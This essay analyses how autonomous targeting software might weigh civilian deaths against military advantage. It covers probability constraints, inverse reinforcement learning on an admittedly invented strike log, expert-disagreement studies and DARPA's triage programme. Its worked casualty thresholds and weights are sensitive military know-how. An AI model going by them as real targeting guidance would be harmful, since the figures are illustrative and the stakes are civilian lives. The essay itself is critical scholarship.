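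Even for one attack, *H* is an average over the possible outcomes. A strike that is certain to kill one person and a strike with a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 both have an *H* of 1. A *probability-based constraint* can distinguish them. For example, the designers could forbid any attack with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of killing over 20 people, which would rule out the second strike but not the first. It is debatable whether the law requires this distinction, but many commanders would want it.

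A probability-based constraint can also replace the infinite penalty for mistakes about the target. The software would attack only if the chance that the target is civilian were below some limit, say 1 per cent. The army would then at least have to state how much error it accepts. But an army that makes 500 attacks, each right at that limit, should expect to attack civilians by mistake five times. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is over 99 per cent.

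The constraint also applies to the software's estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new cases. The search for targets is likely to make this worse, because software that scans thousands of vehicles and keeps those that meet the constraint will tend to keep the ones whose risk it has underestimated.

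Someone must also choose the 1 per cent. Schmitt and Schauss object that any single threshold of certainty fails to reflect how targeting works in practice, and their objection applies to a fixed figure here. The designers could let the limit vary with the number of people at risk and the value of the target, but they would then need a rule for how much extra certainty to require for each person at risk. That rule would put another weight on civilian life, this time inside the constraint.

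Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. The ban on attacking civilians is clearly a requirement. Proportionality is also a requirement, but an awkward one because it requires an acceptable trade-off. A separate limit on each attack prevents nine harmless strikes from offsetting a massacre, but the limit, *H* ≤ *M*/λ, still depends on λ, and the treaty gives no value for λ. One possible source for that value is the decisions commanders have already made.

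## Inferring the weight on civilian lives from past strike decisions

In principle, an armed force could apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to its strike records to infer *w*, the number of points to deduct for each expected civilian death (λ in the reward for proportionality). No force is known to have published records that would let outsiders try this, so the log below and all its figures are invented.

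### A log of 400 decisions

Suppose staff officers propose 400 strikes on fuel depots during a campaign, and one commander decides on all of them. The staff score each depot at 11 points of military advantage, and the proposals differ only in the number of civilian deaths the staff expect.

| Expected deaths | Strikes proposed | Strikes approved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 95 |
| 5 | 100 | 73 |
| 6 | 100 | 27 |
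| 7 | 100 | 5 |

The software also needs an assumption about how the commander decides. The usual one is that approval becomes likelier as the strike's net value, *M* − *wH*, rises:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*M* − *wH*)/σ))

*M* and *H* are the advantage and the expected deaths, as before, and σ (sigma) measures how erratic the commander is. If *M* equals *wH*, he approves half the time. If σ is small, he approves nearly every strike with a positive net value and refuses nearly all the rest. If σ is large, he approves about half of all strikes, regardless of their net value. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the history of the same formula in economics, where researchers use it to infer what people want from what they choose.

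The software finds *w* by guessing and correcting. With σ set at 1 and a first guess of 1.5 for *w*, the formula predicts that the commander will approve strikes with a total of 1,847 expected deaths. The strikes he actually approved total 942, so the guess is too low and the software raises it. At 2.5 the prediction falls to 395, so the guess is too high. At 2 the prediction is 941, almost exactly right. The weight at which the totals match is the one that makes the log most probable.

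The commander still refused five strikes that carried only four expected deaths. Economists generally assume that someone who makes an odd-looking choice saw something the researcher did not, while some IRL methods treat the choice as an error. The calculation is much the same under both assumptions. If he had seen children playing beside those five depots, his refusals would be the best evidence in the log of how he regards civilians, but they would be treated as random in the formula.

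### Two commanders, one log

The software inferred a weight of 2 points per death because the staff had entered 11 as the value of a fuel depot. Suppose a second commander values the depot at 22 points and deducts 4 for each death. Both commanders break even at 5.5 deaths, so they tend to approve strikes with up to five. If the second is also twice as erratic, with a σ of 2, the formula gives both the same chance of approval at every level of harm, because (22 − 4*H*)/2 equals 11 − 2*H*. Further decisions about fuel depots, however many, could not distinguish the two. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes the same limit for travellers.

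This may be harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rescaling a reward only changes its units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. If the second commander doubles every score, the two will agree about every possible target. But the difference matters if they use the same units and actually disagree about depots. If both score an enemy radar at 15 points, the first will accept up to seven deaths to destroy it and the second only three. Software that had learned *w* = 2 from the second commander's log would approve strikes on the radar that he would reject.

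Observing more varied decisions can reveal how much weight a commander puts on civilian lives. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can freely choose the situations in which to observe someone can recover that person's reward, apart from its units, after a small number of experiments. Here, one more decision would distinguish the two commanders. The second would give up a drone, which both men value at 15 points, to destroy a depot with nobody near it, but the first would not. However, the proof assumes a person who always makes the best choice, and an army cannot arrange real strikes as experiments. Exercises are easier to arrange, but a commander may put less weight on civilian lives when nobody will die.

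The formula also assumes that a refusal scores zero. Learners generally need a fixed point like this, and Rawat and Rust warn that choosing it is "far from innocuous". A model with the wrong fixed point can match every past decision and still predict badly once conditions change. If leaving a depot intact should score −4 because the enemy will use the fuel, striking it scores 15 points more than refusing, before any deduction for deaths. A commander who breaks even at 5.5 deaths must then be deducting about 2.7 points for each one, not 2.

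### Harm the commander did not expect

A third commander also values his targets at 22 points and deducts 4 for each death he expects, but he expects only half the deaths that occur. He approves strikes with up to five expected deaths, and they kill up to ten people. Years later, researchers replace his estimates in the log with the true counts. He now appears to break even at 11 deaths, so the software infers a weight of 22 / 11 = 2 points per death. This is half his real weight, because the software can't tell whether he underestimated the deaths or cared less about them.

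The general rule is simple:

learned weight = real weight × (deaths he expected / deaths in the log)

How much this matters depends on the harm estimates that the software receives once it is in use. For targets worth 22 points, it will accept the following:

| Weight in the software | Harm estimates it receives | Most actual deaths it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accurate | 5 |
| 4 | Half the actual deaths | 10 |
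| 2 | Accurate | 10 |
| 2 | Half the actual deaths | 20 |

The commander never knowingly accepted more than five deaths. In the last row, the army trains the software on true counts but keeps using its old estimates, so the error in those estimates counts twice.

Training the software on the estimate the commander had in front of him solves this problem. He breaks even at 5.5 expected deaths, and 22 / 5.5 gives the correct weight of 4, even though his estimates were wrong. The law also judges him on the harm he expected. But this method works only if staff saved the estimate and the commander believed it.

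Counts made after a strike can also be too low, which makes the inferred weight too high. If official records contain one death for every ten that the commander expected, the software will learn a weight of 40, ten times the weight he actually gave to civilian lives.

Errors on this scale are quite possible. For *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine investigation, Khan and Gopal (2017) visited the sites of air strikes in northern Iraq. About one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate that the US-led coalition acknowledged. Their sample came from one part of the country, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere, but a log built from the coalition's records would have been badly wrong for that area. Nobody can correct the learned weight without knowing the ratio in the rule above, and that ratio is unknown without the calibration that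 Lewis found missing from the American method of estimating deaths.

Uneven recording is harder to spot than a general undercount. Investigators might record every death in a district they can reach and only half the deaths in a besieged one. Software that learned to predict casualties from those records would predict half the actual deaths in the besieged district. If it gave each predicted death the same weight in both districts, it would accept twice as many actual deaths in the besieged one.

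### What the theory says about small errors

The third commander violates what Rawat and Rust describe as a strong assumption, that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions are correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows which false assumptions IRL can tolerate. A wrong σ does little harm, because it only rescales the reward. But even a slightly wrong model of consequences can lead to a very large error in the learned reward.

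For example, a hypothetical type of strike might kill nobody nine times in ten and ten civilians the tenth time, so its expected harm is one death. A commander who deducts 2 points per expected death values this strike at 2 points less than a harmless one. A commander who cares nothing for civilians might also deduct 2 points because the strike uses up a scarce missile. The two make the same decisions, so software trained on those decisions could learn either motive. If the next war takes place in denser cities, where the same strike kills ten civilians half the time, the first commander will deduct 10 points and the second will still deduct 2.

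Decisions made in sequence add another ambiguity. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone determines a reward only up to a "state-dependent potential", meaning points that a learner could award for reaching a situation and take back on leaving it. An extra 5 points for flying a drone over a town, cancelled when the drone leaves, would not change the logged decisions. Like the missile's cost, those points could change decisions in a war where events unfold differently. Skalse and Abate find that the ambiguity under the noisy-choice model is low while conditions match those in training, but can be too great to guarantee good behaviour when conditions change.

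Their theorems describe worst cases among all possible reward functions, and an engineer could fairly object that nobody would let the software choose from all of them. In the third commander's log, the only unknown was *w*, and halving the harm only halved the weight. Restricting the reward to a short formula does keep errors in proportion if the formula is right, but if it is wrong, the software may still give an army a plausible value of *w* with no sign of the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a method built on the wrong model of decision-making still returns a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own.

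### Values and mistakes

The third commander's strikes have at least two explanations. He may have deducted 4 points per death and underestimated the deaths, or he may have deducted 2 and estimated them correctly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes the related point that an agent's behaviour does not settle what it believes about the world or what it wants.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model behaviour as the product of a reward, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, well or badly. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. Software that knows nothing about how a commander reasons therefore cannot rule out any reward from the strike log alone. For example, a humane commander would leave the same log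 as one who wanted to kill as many civilians as possible but always did the opposite of what would achieve it.

Scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations like these by preferring the simplest one, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes very little extra code, so the malevolent commander is almost as simple to describe as the humane one. An account in which the commander has no values, and just does whatever the log records, is simpler than a realistic description of either. This part of their argument is less secure than the proof, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and they present some of the results as only semi-formal.

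People can rule out the malevolent commander at once because they bring assumptions about human beings that they could not have derived from the log. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and engineers would have to build them into the software, so somebody has to decide which of a commander's approvals were mistakes. Sometimes this is easy, as with the third commander's underestimates, which are plainly a mistake that investigators could measure. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that anyone who knows a person's biases can work back from behaviour to preferences. That is true here, since correcting for the underestimate turns 2 back into 4. But if he gave less weight to people in a town that supported the enemy, no measurement could establish whether engineers should remove this as a bias or copy it as a value.

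People can also be inconsistent over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone who buys a gym membership, intending to exercise, and then prefers to go home. A commander might similarly approve a plan to wait until a street is empty, then strike early once the target is in view. His first decision implies a high weight on civilian lives, but his second implies a low one. Skalse and Abate prove that, for people who discount the future in this inconsistent way, IRL generally cannot recover enough of the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

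Better models of human reasoning improve prediction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows for people who look only a few steps ahead. In a simulated road-crossing task, its method predicted participants' actions with 65 per cent accuracy, against 55 per cent for a standard method, but the researchers had to assume this form of reasoning in advance. Software could also predict a commander's next approval correctly without capturing the reason for it.

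### Strikes that never reach the log

A casualty cut-off value can remove the most informative decisions from a strike log. Suppose strikes with more than five expected deaths go to a higher command, and the log contains only the strikes that a local commander decided himself. His targets are command posts worth 60 points, and he deducts 2 points per expected death. He approves every strike in the log, since even one with five expected deaths is worth 50 points to him.

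Any weight well below 12 fits this record. The formula fits best at the lowest weight the engineers allow, because a lower weight makes approval more certain. If they allow zero, the software will return zero. Without a separate limit, it would then strike a command post no matter how many civilians would die, whereas the commander would have stopped at about 30 deaths.

If engineers tried to correct this by counting the missing strikes as refusals, they would introduce the opposite error. The commander would seem indifferent between striking and not striking at about 5.5 deaths, and the software would learn a weight of nearly 11 instead of 2.

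*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that he likes paying more for fewer peanuts. Similarly, a commander who used a large bomb because his unit had no small ones would look careless to a learner that assumed he had both.

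They also simulated several types of this error in small grid worlds. For each type, the median loss in the robot's performance was zero, so these mistakes are often harmless, but in the worst cases the robot moved towards the opposite of the true reward. Anyone training software on a strike log therefore needs to know which weapons and alternatives were available for each decision, as well as what the commander chose.

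### Unlawful approvals

The log does not mark which approvals were unlawful, so Kasenberg's warning that people do not always do what is right applies to it. The effect of unlawful approvals on the learned weight depends on how common they are. If an officer who approves everything had handled one in ten of the fuel-depot proposals at every level of harm, the weight would fall only from 2 to about 1.92, and the software would still accept at most five deaths. If such officers had handled half the proposals, the weight would fall to about 1.65 and the software would accept six.

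IRL can therefore treat occasional crimes as noise, but it cannot correct for a unit that routinely carries out excessive strikes, because it would learn that pattern. Lawyers could first remove the unlawful approvals from the log, but they would have to decide which strikes were excessive. The army wanted the software to learn that same judgement, and the lawyers may not agree on it.

Policy also distorts the log. American casualty limits have varied so much between campaigns that logs from different periods would probably yield very different weights. A log from a stricter period might be better to learn from, but choosing it would be a policy decision and would not establish what the law requires.

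*M* − *wH* also leaves out some facts that matter legally. Kasenberg observes that some obligations depend on history. For example, whether you must pay rent today depends on whether you have already paid it this month. The duty to warn civilians is similar. If commanders more readily approve strikes after a warning, and the log does not record warnings, the software will attribute the difference to *w* or to chance.

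### Inferring prohibitions

No military advantage can outweigh the ban on attacking civilians, so the ban is better modelled as a constraint than as a weight. A variant of IRL infers constraints. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2020) describes an algorithm that starts with a known reward and predicts the paths that someone pursuing it would probably take. The algorithm compares these with the paths people actually took, adds the prohibition that best accounts for the difference, and repeats the process until further prohibitions explain little more.

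Applied to strikes, this could explain decisions that a weight alone cannot. Suppose a commander refused ten chances to destroy a 60-point headquarters inside a working hospital, but approved strikes on command posts elsewhere that had the same value. Each strike, refused or approved, had five expected deaths. At *w* = 2 they all have a net value of 50 points, which doesn't explain the refusals. A weight above 12 would explain the refusals but contradict the approvals. A ban on striking hospitals, with *w* still at 2, would explain both.

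*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) represented the constraints with a neural network and tested the method on simulated robots. The learned constraints carried over to robots with different bodies or rewards. This would be valuable in a weapon, because a ban on striking hospitals should hold whatever the mission.

If a commander has had few chances to approve a kind of strike, the fact that he never did is weak evidence of a rule against it. If he would approve half of such strikes without a rule, he would still refuse three in a row by chance one time in eight, but ten in a row only about one time in a thousand. The method also assumes the reward is correct. If staff overstate the value of bridges, commanders' reluctance to bomb them may look like a rule against it. Several rules can also fit the same refusals, such as a ban on striking hospitals,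 large white buildings, or anything in that part of the city.

Unlawful decisions distort the inferred constraints more than they distorted the weight. Both methods learn from people who obey the constraint, and Scobee and Sastry's algorithm cannot infer a ban that the demonstrations violate. One hospital strike in the log, whether a crime or a mistake about the target, could therefore prevent it from inferring that hospitals are protected. A single bad approval in the fuel-depot log would hardly have changed *w*.

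The treaty already states the most important prohibitions, so engineers have little reason to infer them from what soldiers do and can write them in directly, as Arkin's team did. Constraint inference seems better suited to unwritten restraint, such as a unit's habit of not striking a road while farmers take their goods to market. Even then, a lawyer should read the inferred rules before anyone relies on them.

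### Who does this already

No armed force has publicly described a system that learns humanitarian priorities from its strike decisions, though a classified one could exist. Rucker and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to simulated battles, but to infer a force's strategy, not its regard for civilians.

The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Google's engineers used 110 million trips to infer what travellers want, including how they trade time against distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Travellers choose routes for themselves and live with the result, so their choices are reasonable evidence of what they want. A strike log doesn't offer the same evidence about the people harmed, because they made none of the decisions.

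An army that wanted to infer this weight would have some of the data. The American worksheets contain a casualty estimate made before the strike, which is the harm figure a learning algorithm needs. The algorithm would also need records of the refused strikes, the alternatives available at the time, and the value the commander placed on each target. Staff have less reason to keep those records once a strike is over or has been called off.

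## Whether experts agree on what is proportionate

Even with perfect records, an army would have to decide whose judgements its software should learn from. This choice hardly matters if competent people mostly agree on how many deaths a target justifies, but if they disagree, the software will learn the views of whoever supplied the examples. In *Unreliable protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how far experts agree.

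### Two targets and four answers

They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read about two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small airbase. Those who accepted the target as legitimate could then say the attack was allowed only if it put no lives at risk, allowed at almost any risk to life, or allowed up to a number of civilian deaths that they had to name. They could also say they had no reasoned answer.

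Nobody can check such a number against a correct one, so the researchers tested whether the answers were reliable. They looked at whether different people named similar numbers for the same target (convergence), whether people allowed more deaths for the more valuable target (sensitivity), and whether irrelevant details changed the answers (robustness). The irrelevant details were the order of the two targets, whether the participant had been shown a number beforehand, and whether the question was about a future attack or a past one.

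The experts' answers were more sensitive to military value than the public's. Both academics and officers allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, while the public's answers for the two were nearly identical. The public also split about evenly between "no risk", "almost any risk" and a number. Academics and officers chose the two extremes less often, as one would expect of people who understand that a real military gain justifies some incidental harm but not an unlimited amount. This is a good reason to train software on experts' answers, since software trained on the public's answers would learn to ignore military value.

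The academics were as easily swayed as the public. The officers showed no significant bias, but the study could have missed a modest effect because its 234 officers were divided among different versions of the questions.

### How far apart the answers were

The experts failed the convergence test badly. *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019), the Israel Democracy Institute's summary of the research project that included the experiment, reports that for the headquarters, the median answer among academics who named a number was 125 deaths, and the 75th percentile was 450 deaths higher than the 25th. Since no answer could be below zero, at least a quarter of these academics must have accepted 450 deaths or more. Even the middle fifth of their answers covered a range of 100 deaths.

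The officers' median was 50, and the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles was 183. That gap was about 3.7 times their median, close to the academics' 3.6 times, so the officers' answers were closer together than the academics' mainly because their numbers were lower. These figures leave out everyone who answered "no risk" or "almost any risk", so the full disagreement was wider.

American academics and officers had higher medians than their non-American counterparts and agreed less among themselves. In general, groups with higher medians had wider spreads. The researchers connect this with "psychic numbing", people's tendency to become less sensitive to differences in the number of lives as the numbers grow.

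In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says the team had hoped experts would supply the coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths. He concluded that "nobody can actually say what this number should be". In the reward *M* − λ*H*, this coefficient is 1/λ.

However, the experiment could not isolate that coefficient because the scenarios did not specify the military value. One officer might think that destroying the headquarters would end the war within a week, and another that the enemy would replace it by morning. They could put the same weight on civilian lives and still name very different numbers. This weakens the study as evidence of moral disagreement, but an army would still face the differing answers, because its commanders also have to judge what a headquarters is worth.

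Real commanders also have intelligence reports, legal advisers and standing orders, which might make their decisions more similar. But orders such as a casualty cut-off value can also make commanders agree for reasons unrelated to the law. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with fuller scenarios or with other armed forces, so 125 and 50 are best read as answers about one briefly described headquarters.

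### Lawyers judging a targeted killing

An earlier experiment gives a better idea of where some of the disagreement comes from. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, questioned 331 Israeli legal experts in June and July 2013, about half of them master's students in law. Each read one of 16 versions of a plan for an air strike to kill two members of Islamic Jihad in Gaza. The versions combined four aims with four levels of risk to other people.

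The probability that a lawyer judged the plan proportionate rose by 20 percentage points when the aim was to prevent a rocket attack rather than punish one. It rose by about 24 points when the targets' car was outside Gaza City, where fewer bystanders were at risk. The size of the threat had no detectable effect. Lawyers who read that a similar attack had killed three people were no more likely to approve the plan than those who read that it had injured two. The researchers suggest that the wording may explain this, since respondents may have thought that the toll of a rocket attack depended largely on luck. Still, a formula that depends on *M* needs experts whose judgments reflect how much an attack would achieve, and these lawyers' judgments clearly changed with the type of aim but not with the size of the threat.

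The lawyers' politics were more strongly linked to their judgements than either of the facts that affected those judgements. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers put the probability of approval at 90.9 per cent for lawyers on the right, 78.1 per cent for those in the centre and 52.1 per cent for those on the left. The correlation is large, but it does not establish cause, because researchers cannot assign lawyers their politics at random. The link was just as clear under a more structured legal test, in which a plan had to pass separate questions about its aim, its effectiveness, the alternatives and the balance of harm and advantage.

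Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, however, found no sign that the facts affected hawks and doves differently. Both groups seemed to adjust their judgement by similar amounts but from different starting points. If so, a learning system could infer a shared weight for the facts and leave a government to set the starting point openly. But the evidence is weak, because a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate difference in the weights, and the plans described the risk to bystanders only in words, not as a number of expected deaths.

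### Knowing how the attack turned out

Experts reviewing a strike log for unlawful approvals would have to disregard how each strike turned out, as the law requires. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether people can do this.

*How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) describes the experiment's design, in which one of three scenarios drew on a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The strike hit two stolen fuel trucks and killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians. German prosecutors cleared the officers who had called it in, finding that they had not known civilians were there. All participants read the same facts about the decision, but some then read that civilians had died and others that none had.

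The researchers tested Israeli students with and without field combat experience, students in Melbourne, and Australian officers. All four groups showed outcome bias, tending to call the attack unlawful if civilians had died and lawful if they had not. The Israeli students with combat experience showed the least bias. Combat experience may well reduce the bias, though people who serve in combat units may differ from other students in other ways.

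If reviewers know the death toll, some of their legal opinions will merely reflect it. Hiding the outcome from them is an easy remedy for obscure strikes, but it would hardly work for one as famous as Kunduz.

### What an average conceals

When experts disagree, averaging their answers reduces random error. If an officer's answers vary around 50 from one day to the next, the average of many will be close to 50. But averaging does not remove a bias they all share or settle a disagreement of principle.

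Suppose one expert would accept up to 10 deaths to destroy a headquarters worth 1,000 points, and another would accept up to 250. The first is deducting 100 points per death and the second 4. Engineers could combine them in at least three ways:

| What the engineers combine | Result | Most deaths the software accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two limits | 130 deaths | 130 |
| Square root of the two limits multiplied together | 50 deaths | 50 |
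| Average of the two weights | 52 points per death | 19 |

All three are ordinary statistical methods, yet the highest limit is nearly seven times the lowest, and neither expert holds any of the three resulting views. A median is no use with only two experts. With more, it resists outliers, which is why the researchers relied on it. If 99 experts accept 50 deaths and one accepts 100,000, the mean is about 1,050 and the median is still 50. But the median would also be 50 if all 100 experts agreed on 50, so it doesn't measure how much they disagree.

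Inverse reinforcement learning would hide the disagreement in another way. If the two experts had each decided half the strikes in a log, approvals and refusals would be about equally common between 10 and 250 deaths. A model with a single weight would fit these decisions with a large σ, so the disagreement between two consistent experts would appear as inconsistency in one commander.

Researchers could separate differences in principle from noise by giving each person the same case twice, a few weeks apart. If one person answers 10 both times and another answers 250 both times, they really disagree. In the headquarters experiment, each participant judged each target only once, so the published spread combines disagreement with noise. Choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly among options whose features vary, could also show how much weight each person gives to harm and to advantage.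 The Australian Army Research Centre has published a study that used this method to examine how AI support affects battlefield decisions.

Even if each expert's view could be measured perfectly, someone would still have to decide which experts to include. Software trained to match the median academic would accept 125 deaths at the headquarters, while software trained to match the median officer would accept 50. Adding American officers to the sample would tend to raise the officers' figure, and adding Israeli officers would tend to lower it. Officers can claim to know best how valuable a headquarters is, but they also have an interest in destroying it. None of the three groups represented the civilians who would live nearby. Choosing a group for the software to match is therefore a political decision, and so is choosing a single reference person, as a DARPA programme has tried to do.

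### Reasonable disagreement

Lawyers can reply that the law never required the agreement the experiment tested for. Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, argue that reasonable commanders will often differ over how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and that the rule favours flexibility over consistency. A commander who draws the line at 50 civilian deaths and one who draws it at 125 may both be acting lawfully.

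This is a good answer to the objection that disagreement makes the rule meaningless. It helps engineers much less, because their software needs a definite λ, or a definite threshold *p*, to compare harm with advantage. A commander can reconsider how much weight to give civilian harm in a difficult case, while the software applies the same figure to every attack until somebody changes it. The range is also uncomfortably wide. If every answer between the academics' 25th and 75th percentiles counts as reasonable, the rule permits a commander to stop at 125 deaths or at 450.

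Experts may not need to agree on every case for a limit to work. Engineers could program the software to block only those attacks that nearly all experts consider excessive, and leave the rest to people. On these figures, the limit would be very high. The academics' 25th percentile must lie between zero and their median of 125, so their 75th lies between 450 and 575. Blocking only what three-quarters of them would reject means allowing at least 450 deaths at the headquarters. The officers' 75th percentile is between 183 and 233. Such a limit might prevent a massacre, but it would settle few of the cases that commanders find hard. Experts may agree more closely about small attacks, such as whether destroying one mortar justifies five deaths, but this experiment did not test them.

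### Procedure and character

Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, responds to the lack of an agreed number by arguing that the proportionality principle should focus on what an army does before it decides to attack and how it investigates the harm afterwards. Software is well suited to the first part, since it could block a weapon's release until someone has verified the target within the past hour, recorded a casualty estimate and compared at least one alternative weapon. An inspector could check that these steps took place without knowing anyone's value for λ.

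But an army can complete every step and still approve an excessive attack, because somebody has to decide whether the expected deaths are too many. Investigations afterwards are prone to outcome bias, which Broude and Levy found at that stage. Procedure is still worth requiring because it improves the information behind the decision to attack.

Three of the researchers behind the headquarters experiment, de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, went further in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), arguing that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer commanders practical guidance. They propose using virtue ethics, which judges conduct mainly by the character it expresses, to assess proportionality. On that approach, a commander who agonises over an attack expected to kill 50 people and looks for an alternative might deserve more trust than one who approves an attack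 expected to kill 40 without reading the estimate.

This could be sensible advice for choosing and training officers. It is much harder to use as an objective for software, because a log of a good commander's approvals shows how many deaths he accepted but little of the care he took in deciding. Two commanders of equally good character might also set different limits, one at 10 deaths and the other at 250, and engineers would have to choose between them.

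## Matching a machine to a chosen human decision-maker: DARPA's In the Moment

DARPA launched the research programme In the Moment in March 2022. It deals with disagreement among experts by choosing one trusted person and trying to make software decide as that person would. Of the publicly known military programmes, it comes closest to inferring ethical priorities from human decisions, though it concerns medicine rather than weapons. Its test cases come from triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first when there are too many for the available medics. Experienced medics often disagree about the order, and in the hardest cases there is no agreed answer to check a decision against.

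The software is meant to make decisions as well as give advice. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes a programme description under which the software should be able to take on "human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities", which means that nobody reviews each decision before it takes effect. DARPA planned two years of work on triage in small units and another 18 months on mass-casualty events. It hired Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax to build the software, and CACI to evaluate it.

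The programme has no right answers to score against, so it tests whether people would delegate the decision. Its manager, Matt Turek, described the procedure in I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*. A version of the software matched to human attributes, an unmatched baseline and a human professional all decide the same cases. Other triage professionals then read the decisions without knowing who or what made them, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. This measures the professionals' trust in a decision-maker, which may be high even if its patients do worse.

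### From a medic to a profile

The researchers first choose a set of attributes, which are stable tendencies that they think lead experts to make different decisions. One is the priority a medic gives to the number of lives saved. A medic who scores high on it may treat several moderately injured soldiers before a badly wounded one if that saves more people. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) measured such attributes with psychological questionnaires and with short written dilemmas called probes, each designed to bring out one attribute.

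Written probes avoid several faults of a strike log because the researchers know exactly which facts and options the medic had. The researchers must still assume which attributes matter, and they cannot use the answers to test that assumption, so a profile, like a log, can miss something that mattered to the medic.

Cohn and colleagues record each attribute as a probability distribution because different patterns of scores can have the same average. If one medic scores 0.5 on every probe and another scores 0 on half of them and 1 on the rest, both average 0.5. The researchers compare profiles using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which can be scaled to run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, as with these two medics.

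But a distribution doesn't record which patient got which answer. Suppose the second medic's 1s were all for children and her 0s all for adults. Software that did the reverse would have the same distribution, so the divergence would be 0 even though the two disagreed about every patient.

The small number of probes is another weakness. Preliminary work suggested that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 probes per person in each scenario. Cohn and colleagues used fewer and smoothed the answers into a curve, which fills the gaps but adds no information about the medic. A medic who would choose the high option 70 per cent of the time could easily choose it anywhere from four to nine times in ten probes.

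### Six attributes and 62 scenarios

Kitware and its partners published a set of triage dilemmas that other researchers have since reused. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, defined six attributes, partly from interviews with triage experts:

| Attribute | What someone with a high score tends to do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules, even when an exception would save time or effort | 3 |
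| Fairness | Treat people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefer a narrower range of outcomes, even if the expected result is somewhat worse | 8 |
| Continuing care | Keep treating current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Try to save the most people, even if that means withholding care from those unlikely to benefit | 21 |

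Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each answer as high or low on an attribute, and at least one colleague reviewed the labels. The researchers then tried to steer four small language models towards high or low targets without retraining them. They added text to each model's instructions describing the attribute and how someone high or low in it behaves.

Because a language model's answers vary between attempts, they also sampled five answers under the "high" description and five under the "low" one. For a high target, an option gains a point each time the model picks it under the high description and loses a point each time the model picks it under the low one. If a model picks treatment A three times and B twice when told to be fair, and A all five times when told to be unfair, A scores 3 − 5 = −2 and B scores 2 − 0 = 2. The software therefore chooses B, although the model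 picked A in eight of its ten answers. Scoring the difference shows the effect of the description even when a model tends to give the same answer whatever its instructions.

Before steering, the best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, gave the desired answer 49 per cent of the time for high targets and 51 per cent for low ones. After both steps, the figures were 83 and 86 per cent. After the same steps, Falcon 7B was below 50 per cent on both.

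So some language models can follow instructions about values. The experiment did not test whether they can match a particular person, because the targets were only "high" and "low" and the researchers had designed the labels to be obvious.

### The thief and the bystander

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025), a paper about Kitware's software for comparing such systems, reports how one language model handled a case in which a medic has to choose whom to treat. A car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without steering, the model treated the thief first because of his injuries. When steered toward high moral desert, it treated the other person first and cited that person's greater "moral merit".

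The example also shows that the attributes can conflict. Fairness, as Hu and colleagues define it, does not depend on past actions, so it gives no reason to put the thief second. If a medic scored high on both fairness and moral desert, someone would have to decide which counted for more.

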